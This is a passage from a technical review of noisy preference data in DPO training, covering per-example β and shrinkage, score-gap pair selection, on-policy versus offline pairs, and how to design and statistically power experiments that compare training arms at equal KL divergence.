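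The usual shrinkage is right when developers replace a rejected pair with two new responses. If they instead rescore the same two responses with a noisy AI judge until the score passes a threshold, the final score is much weaker evidence than it appears.

### When β depends on the margin it controls

A reward model's score stays the same during training, but the policy's own margin does not. If a trainer sets β from that margin, β affects the policy, which changes the margin, which changes β again.

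For example, in the earlier group of similar pairs, where 80% of the labels agree, DPO settles at β·d = 1.39. Let M = 0.1·d be the policy's margin, and suppose the trainer recalculates β from M at each step but treats β as a constant when computing the gradient. The table shows where d settles under four rules.

| Rule for β | Final d |
|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 13.9 |
| 0.1 · (1 + 0.6·M) | 9.0 |
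| 0.1 / (1 + 0.5·M) | 45 |
| 0.1 / (1 + M) | No limit |

Under the last rule, β·d equals M/(1 + M), which is always below 1 and so never reaches 1.39. Each step raises d, which lowers β and moves the target further away. The labels are the same in every row, so the differences in d don't reflect how noisy the pairs are.

Raising β as the margin grows makes the loop stable, while lowering it can cause runaway feedback. ε-DPO usually lowers β on pairs with positive margins, so its shared β can keep falling as more margins become positive. This may be one reason a larger ε moved the policy away from the reference model faster.

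*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the policy's margin to choose training pairs, and presents this reward's continued alignment with the policy during training as an advantage. The same property is a drawback when setting β, because it creates a feedback loop. Chittepu and colleagues treat the margin from the weaker preference as fixed when they compute each update, and their slowly updated copy of the policy slows the loop further but doesn't eliminate it.

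A trainer can break the loop by measuring the margins once and freezing them. *ξ-DPO* (2026) sets its target margin from quantiles of the gaps under the initial policy, without repeated training. Raising the quantile to 99.9% on a dataset with small gaps made results much worse and the text repetitive, and lowering it to 95% on a dataset with large gaps also hurt results. In ordinary DPO, d is zero for every pair at the start, so frozen margins would have to come from a reward model or an earlier training run.

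### Experiments with extreme and moderate gaps

Xiao and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how to choose pairs by score. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt from the UltraFeedback dataset and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt they then picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations (σ) on either side of it. These seven form 21 pairs. They trained four base models on each type of pair, producing 84 policies.

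Pairing a response scored two standard deviations above the mean with one scored two below usually worked best. The table comes from a follow-up with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 400 responses per prompt, where the preferred response is always the highest-scoring one. The second column is the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2. The last column is a calculated estimate of how many labels would be right if noise and true quality contributed equally to the scores.

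| Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 | Labels right, if half the variance is noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | over 99.9% |
| Mean − 2σ | 49.1% | over 99.9% |
| Mean − σ | 48.3% | 99.8% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 98% |
| Mean + σ | 42.3% | 92% |
| Mean + 2σ | 28.4% | 75% |

Noisy labels could explain the poor results at the bottom of the table, although two responses of similar quality also give the policy less to learn from. Label noise does not explain the drop in the first row unless the reward model occasionally makes very large errors. The seven-point gap between the first two rows is also much larger than the benchmark's usual standard error, which was below two points in the experiments described earlier.

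The 200-response experiment gives further evidence that the drop is real. Xiao and colleagues tried rejecting the responses closest to three and four standard deviations below the mean. The lowest of 200 normal draws is typically about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so both settings usually pick the lowest response and are close to repeats of the run that rejects it. They scored 44.1% and 43.6%, compared with 43.1% for rejecting the lowest response and 48.1% for rejecting the one closest to two standard deviations below.

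Xiao and colleagues suggest that extreme gaps saturate the DPO loss, leaving little to learn, but this cannot be the whole explanation because the loss contains the policy's margin, not the reward model's score. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that when training starts from the reference model, the first update gives every pair the same gradient weight, whatever its score gap. Saturation can begin only once the policy has learned to separate the pair. Xiao and colleagues also found that pairs of the best and worst responses had the lowest training loss, which suggests overfitting. The worst of 400 responses may have an obvious flaw that the policy learns to recognize without improving its better responses.

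All the Llama runs used β = 0.01. Wu and colleagues found in their β-DPO experiments that a larger β worked better for pairs with larger gaps, so a larger β might have improved the results for the extreme pairs. The experiment didn't tune β separately for each type of pair, so it can't show how much of the seven-point drop comes from the pairs and how much from an unsuitable β.

Xiao and colleagues recommend pairing the best of all the responses with the worst of five random ones. This prevents the decline caused by adding more samples, but the benefit over a well-tuned ordinary recipe may be small. They report 49.1% for their method with 400 responses per prompt, and cite an earlier DPO result of 48.2% with only five.

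*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* also varied the minimum gap, but between scores on a written rubric. Raising the minimum from one point to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. It raised the share of pairs in which the preferred response came from a teacher model from about 30% to 35–38%. Any difference in the results could therefore come from the gap, the amount of data or the source of the responses.

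A large gap does not guarantee a good preferred response either, since a mediocre response can be far better than a terrible one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that DPO has no direct signal to raise the probability of excellent responses that are missing from the comparisons, so developers should look for high quality as well as clear preferences. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that results improved as the preferred response got better when the rejected response was two standard deviations below the mean.

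### Responses from the policy or from other models

Pairs also differ in where their responses come from. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares on-policy pairs, generated by the policy being trained, with offline pairs from an existing dataset. Both sets used UltraFeedback prompts and were labelled by the same preference model, so differences in labelling can't explain the results. The table gives the change in AlpacaEval 2 score, in percentage points, after one round of DPO.

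| Starting model | How often its responses beat the offline ones | Offline pairs | On-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 40% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B after a round of offline pairs | 66% | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 | 23% | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Models learned more from whichever source had better responses, with one exception in these runs. After a round of on-policy training, Zephyr's responses won 58% of the time, but offline pairs still improved it more, by 8.5 points compared with 5.5 for on-policy pairs.

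A further test separated the quality of the responses from their source, using pairs generated by Llama-3 that were better but less varied than the offline ones. These pairs improved the original Zephyr by only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the offline pairs. After Zephyr had trained on offline pairs, the Llama-3 pairs added 8.6 points, while more offline pairs added only 3.0. The variety of the responses seems to matter more at first, and their quality later.

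For a per-example β, the change between rounds matters most. As Zephyr improves, its responses to a prompt change, and so do the true gaps between them. A prior fitted to the offline pairs, or to the first round of on-policy pairs, may be wrong by the second round, so the trainer should refit it each round.

### Sample splitting

A simple way to avoid the winner's curse is to choose pairs with one set of scores and measure the gap with another. In the eight-response example, an independent second score would give the correct average gap of 2.0 without any prior.

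The drawback is that neither selection nor estimation uses all the data. Suppose each response has two independent scores, each with a noise variance of 1. Choosing pairs by the average of both scores gives a true gap of 2.3, while choosing by one score gives 2.0, which is 13% smaller. In Andrews and colleagues' simulations of the job-training trial, using half the data for selection reduced the average effect of the chosen site by more than 25%. Estimating each pair's gap from the second score alone is also less accurate, with a mean squared error of 2.0, compared with 0.67 for a posterior mean based on both scores if the prior is right.

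Geneticists reduce this waste by splitting the data many times. As *Winner’s curse in rare variant analysis* describes, they draw a random sample of individuals with replacement, use it to select genetic variants, and estimate the variants' effects both in that sample and in the people left out. They then correct the original estimate by the average difference between the two.

Splitting takes less scoring when the trainer only wants to check the shrinkage factor. The trainer can get fresh scores for some of the selected pairs and fit a line through the origin that predicts the new gap from the old one. In the eight-response example, the slope is one half, which is the right factor, and 1,000 pairs would determine it with a standard error of about 0.013. This works even on best-and-worst pairs because choosing by the old score doesn't change the slope, as in Senn's simulation.

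The second score's errors must be independent of the first's. If half the noise variance came from a bias that both reward models share, such as a preference for long answers, the slope would be 0.75, and the trainer would shrink too little. Running the same reward model twice would give a slope of 1 if it always gives the same score to the same text.

When only one score is available, a trainer can still use the method behind Chen's comparison of Census tracts. If a score x has normal noise with a known variance σ², the trainer draws a random number z with the same variance and a mean of zero, and makes two copies:

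x + √c · z  and  x − z/√c

The errors in the two copies are independent, with variances of (1 + c)·σ² and (1 + 1/c)·σ². With c = 0.1, the first copy is almost as precise as the original, so choosing pairs with it reduces the true gap by only about 2%. The second copy has 11 times the original noise variance and is nearly useless for a single pair, but averaged over 60,000 pairs it would measure the mean true gap with a standard error of about 0.02. The trainer has to add the noise to all eight scores and choose the pairs again, so this method also requires the scores that many datasets discard. It also relies on the assumed σ². If the real noise variance is larger, the errors in the two copies are correlated, and the check will understate the winner's curse.

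## Building and testing a per-example scheme

With a little extra annotation, a training team can estimate how noisy its preference data are and set β accordingly. Suppose a team has 60,000 pairs, of which 29,500 are about coding, 29,500 about creative writing and 1,000 about medicine. Each pair has one annotator's rating of how much better the first response is than the second, and the order of the responses is random. The example assumes that one rating point equals one unit of reward margin, but in practice the team would have to fit this conversion to held-out choices.

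### Choosing the unit

The team first decides which examples will share a noise estimate. Estimating noise separately for each pair requires several ratings per pair. Grouping by prompt makes sense when each prompt has several responses, because all of them should share one β. Grouping by annotator helps if some people are much more careful than others, and grouping by domain helps if some subjects are harder to judge.

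Smaller units capture more of the real differences in noise, but they need more data. Suppose two annotators rate the same pairs with independent errors. Their ratings have covariance τ² and each has variance τ² + σ², so their correlation is τ²/(τ² + σ²), which is the shrinkage factor for a single rating. With m pairs rated twice, an estimated correlation r has a standard error of about (1 − r²)/√m. Estimating a factor of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 225 pairs, which is feasible to collect for a domain but rarely for an individual annotator.

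The team in the example chooses domains. It can still distinguish between pairs in the same domain that have different numbers of ratings, because averaging n independent ratings divides the noise variance by n.

### Estimating the noise and the prior

The team draws a random sample from each domain before filtering any pairs by score. It asks a different annotator for a second rating of each sampled pair and keeps these pairs out of training. Half the average squared difference between the two ratings estimates the noise variance, and the average of their product estimates τ².

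| Domain | Pairs rated twice | Noise variance of one rating | Prior variance τ² | Shrinkage factor | Standard error of the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Writing | 1,000 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Medicine | 20 | 4 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

This takes 2,020 extra ratings, about 3% of the dataset's size. Fitting τ² by domain assumes that pairs within a domain are similar enough to share a prior. The formulas also treat ratings as continuous, which is doubtful for a scale with only a few points. For such scales, Raj suggests a Beta-binomial model or one with heavier tails than a normal distribution.

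If language models supply the ratings, asking the same model twice with the same prompt will miss much of the noise. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied errors from the choice of judge model and prompt wording. In two applications, standard errors that ignored these sources were 53% to 70% too small. An error of that size in σ_i would understate the noise variance by a factor of 4.5 to 11. The second rating should come from a different model with a differently worded prompt.

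### Computing β_i

Suppose an ordinary search gives a best uniform β of 0.1. Across coding and writing, τ² and the noise variance both average 2.5, so the best uniform shrinkage factor is 0.5. That β already includes this shrinkage, so β0 is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Dividing β0 by each domain's shrinkage factor gives β = 0.0625 for coding and β = 0.25 for writing. A writing pair with three ratings would have a noise variance of 1.33, a shrinkage factor of 0.43 and a β of 0.117.

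This step assumes that the search found a high β because of noise. The cause might instead be a learning rate that was too high or a run that was too long, so the team should also try multiplying all the β_i by a common factor.

The team makes β_i act as shrinkage in DPO by using the soft label logistic(ĝ_i), which gives each pair a finite target of d = ĝ_i/β_i. It also multiplies each pair's loss by 2·b_i, which is 1.6 for coding and 0.4 for writing, so at the start of training a given soft label pushes the policy equally hard in both domains, and as hard as it would under the uniform β. For a pair with a rating of 2, the target is d = 32 in coding and d = 8 in writing, compared with d = 20 in both under the uniform β.

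### Bounds and the fallback

The lower bound on β_i is β0, since a shrinkage factor cannot exceed 1. The upper bound protects against bad noise estimates, because the formula gives a very large β_i when the estimated factor is close to zero. *SP^2DPO* keeps β_i between 0.03 and 0.3 so that no single pair can dominate training.

Suppose our team sets an upper bound of 0.5 on β, which means keeping at least 10% of every estimate. A few hundred writing pairs have only a rating from a cheap AI judge, with a noise variance of 24. Their factor is 0.04, so the formula gives β = 1.25. Reducing this to 0.5 would keep 10% of each estimate instead of 4%. By the earlier error formula, keeping more than twice the right fraction produces more error than ignoring the estimate, so the team should drop these pairs.

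The team should keep the uniform β for a domain whose own factor is too uncertain. An estimated factor b̂ helps only if its squared standard error is smaller than the squared difference between the true factor and the uniform factor c. On average, the observed (b̂ − c)² overstates that squared difference by the squared standard error. The team should therefore use b̂ only when it differs from c by more than √2 (about 1.4) standard errors.

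The rule requires a factor to differ from 0.5 by at least 0.20. Coding and writing pass easily, but the medical factor differs by only 0.10, so medical pairs keep β = 0.1 and a loss weight of 1. Raj recommends a similar fallback for annotators with fewer than five ratings.

### Four training arms

If the new policy scores better than the old one, shrinkage is only one possible reason. The team can separate the main explanations by training four versions on the same pairs, with the same soft labels and the same number of settings tried for each:

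- The uniform arm uses one well-tuned β.
- The shuffled arm uses the scheme's β_i values and loss weights, randomly reassigned among examples.
- The weights-only arm uses the scheme's loss weights but a single β.
- The full scheme gives each example its own β_i and weight.

The weights-only arm is needed because loss weights and β have different effects. *SP^2DPO* proves that no fixed set of weights can reproduce a per-example β throughout training. For example, the gradient from a hard label with β = 0.25 is 2.5 times the gradient with β = 0.1 when d = 0, but 0.14 times when d = 20.

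| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The full scheme beats the other three | Matching β to the noise helps |
| The full scheme and shuffled arm tie, and both beat uniform | Mixing values of β helps, or the uniform β was badly tuned |
| The full scheme and weights-only arm tie, and both beat uniform | Giving noisy pairs less influence is enough |
| The full scheme ties with uniform, and shuffled is worse | The noise estimates are informative, but too weak to beat a tuned β |
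| The full scheme is worse than uniform | The prior is wrong for some domain, or the noise estimates are bad |
| All four tie | The noise levels are too similar, or pooling across pairs has already removed most of the noise |

When pairs in the same domain have different β_i, a second shuffle of these values within each domain is useful. If the shuffle doesn't hurt performance, the team needs only one β per domain.

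*SP^2DPO* comes closest to this design among the published experiments. Language models rated the size of each difference and their confidence in it, and the method multiplied the two ratings to set β. One control arm drew each β at random between 0.03 and 0.3. Another used the same β for every example, choosing the best of three values. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for the three models tested in every arm. The method in the last row used combined ratings from three language models, each given three prompts.

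| Rule for β | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.02 | 39.35 | 32.02 |
| Tuned uniform | 7.45 | 41.08 | 34.80 |
| Set for each pair | 6.82 | 41.02 | 34.19 |

The per-pair rule beat random values on all three models but never beat the tuned β. Other versions of the rule beat the tuned β by 0.10 points on Qwen and 1.07 points on Gemma, but they were chosen as the best of at least nine versions by their scores on the same benchmark.

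These results provide little evidence about shrinkage, because the rule gives the highest β to the clearest pairs, while shrinkage would give them the lowest. The random values also came from a uniform distribution instead of a shuffle of the method's own values, so the two arms may have had different average β, which could explain the difference between them. Each random arm also used only one seed.

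*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) uses better-matched controls to test a method for constructing preference pairs. Its four arms, including one with randomly chosen and randomly labelled pairs, share prompts, candidate responses and DPO settings. Each arm has three training runs with different seeds, and the analysis compares arms on the same patients' cases.

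### Comparing at equal KL

The four policies will probably end up at different distances from the reference model, and distance alone can change their scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a related loss called SLiC, each with seven values of β. As KL divergence increased, win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell. The fall is called over-optimization because the policy gets worse even as it fits the training objective better. With a weak KL penalty, the largest models did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

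Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a curve of the form s·(a − b·log s), where s is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants. If this curve describes the gain over the reference model, a policy gets 95% of the maximum gain at half the optimal KL divergence, 92% at twice the optimum, and 61% at four times the optimum. With a maximum gain of 30 points, moving from the optimum to twice that divergence would lower the gain by about 2.3 points, which is as large as many published differences between methods.

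Using the same β in every arm would not solve this problem, since IPO generally ended up at a lower KL divergence than DPO with the same β. Training loss is not a good guide either, because Rafailov and colleagues found that neither it nor accuracy on preference pairs reliably predicted win rates within a model size.

More recent experiments with larger models gave similar results. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose over the first few epochs and then dropped on every base model tested. Stopping at the lowest evaluation loss did not select the best available policy. The paper's own method trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses that all of them support. With enough policies, its win rate levelled off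 instead of dropping.

The team also has to measure KL divergence on responses that the policy generates, because the log-ratio margins of the training pairs can be small even when the policy has moved far from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, A, B and C, in which the data contain one preference for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is equally low if the policy splits its probability between A and B or puts nearly all of it on C, which never appears in the data. If the reference model gave each response a probability of one third, the KL divergence is 0.41 in the first case and about 1.10 in the second, although d can be zero in both. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) links this lack of constraint on unseen responses to likelihood displacement, in which the preferred and rejected responses both become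 less likely during training.

The team multiplies all the β values in each arm by several common factors, such as 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and saves several checkpoints from each run. It then plots each checkpoint's quality against its KL divergence and compares the arms at the same divergence. Lee and colleagues compared ε-DPO with other methods on a plot of this kind, and *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) does the same for reinforcement learning methods. Each arm needs enough runs to distinguish real differences from noise. When *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared its method with PPO on such a plot, most of the visible differences appeared to be noise.

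The team should also report each arm's best score, since moving further from the reference model isn't always harmful. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), which introduced TR-DPO, found that TR-DPO produced better responses than DPO at the same KL divergence and that its responses stayed good at larger divergences. A comparison at a single divergence would hide the advantage of a method that can safely move further.

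Only the total KL divergence should be equal across arms, because the full scheme is meant to move the policy further on coding and less on writing. For small changes to the policy, the expected reward gain is proportional to the average of d·g, and the KL divergence is proportional to the average of d². Averaged over coding and writing, the full scheme raises both the reward gain and the KL divergence by 36% over the uniform arm. Multiplying its β_i by 1.17 brings the KL divergence back to the uniform arm's level and leaves a 17% larger reward gain. By the same calculation, the shuffled arm's reward gain is 14% smaller than the uniform arm's. The weights-only arm would match the uniform arm if each prompt were a separate problem, so any gain it shows must come from network weights shared across prompts.

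The real gain from the full scheme could be much smaller. If the reference model assigns about equal probability to two responses, d = 20 and d = 32 both put almost all the probability on the same response.

### A simulation with known noise

With real annotators, the team never sees the true margins. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem by treating a fixed "gold" reward model as the source of true preferences. They trained a proxy reward model on its labels, optimized policies against the proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. Our team could take true margins from a gold model, add noise with a different variance in each domain, and run all four arms.

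The team can calculate some of the results in advance. Suppose the true values for coding and writing match the team's estimates, while medical pairs have a noise variance of 4 and a τ² of 9. The table gives the expected squared error in the margins. The last row gives the error if the team uses the writing factor for medical pairs because both domains are equally noisy.

| Rule | Coding | Writing | Medicine | All pairs |
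|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 1.28 |
| Shuffled | 1.69 | 1.69 | 4.40 | 1.74 |
| Full scheme, with the fallback for medicine | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3.25 | 0.84 |
| Full scheme, treating medicine as writing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5.92 | 0.89 |

The version in the last row lowers the average error by 31% compared with the uniform rule but raises the medical error by 82%. Medical pairs are less than 2% of the data, so this increase barely affects the average. The team should therefore report results for the worst-served domain alongside the average, in both the simulation and the real test. Raj similarly recommends a separate check on minority annotators wherever rare, extreme preferences matter.

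The simulation should also include a run in which every domain is equally noisy. The full scheme should have no advantage there, so a gain would point to a flaw in the comparison. Another run could give the scheme the true noise variances, to show how much estimating them reduces its performance.

A third test could add an error that all pairs share, such as a bonus for longer responses. Rafailov and colleagues found that policies kept closer to the reference model relied more on length, so a scheme that sets a high β in the noisiest domain might make this bias worse there.

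### How many prompts the test needs

With AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, the standard error at a win rate of 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5/805), or about 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of ±3.5 points. Published standard errors are slightly smaller, probably because the judge can give a probability instead of a win or loss. For example, *AlphaPO* (2025) reports length-controlled scores of 53.0% for its method and 51.7% for SimPO on one Llama model, with standard errors of about 1.5 points each.

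If the uniform arm's win rate is 20 points above the reference model's, a 17% larger gain would add about 3.3 points. Assuming the two scores are independent, their difference has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the test could easily miss a 3.3-point effect.

Comparing the arms prompt by prompt is more precise, because a prompt that is hard for one policy is usually hard for the others. AlpacaEval allows this because every model answers the same fixed set of instructions, as *RainbowPO* (2024) describes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that on many benchmarks the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. Here that would be 1.8 points, instead of 2.5 without pairing. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.3 points, the team would need about 1,800 prompts with pairing, or twice as many without it.

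Generating several answers to each prompt lets a test detect even smaller differences. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to find the difference significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over several answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the paired differences and their standard errors along with the scores, and gives standard-error formulas for benchmarks with groups of related questions.

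Adding prompts doesn't remove the error from using a single judge. In tests on Chatbot Arena data, Messing found that ordinary 95% confidence intervals became less reliable as the sample grew, because they narrowed around an estimate that still contained judge error. The benchmark's standard error also omits variation between training runs. If that variation has a standard deviation of one point, including it raises the standard error of a comparison with one run per arm from 1.8 to 2.3 points.
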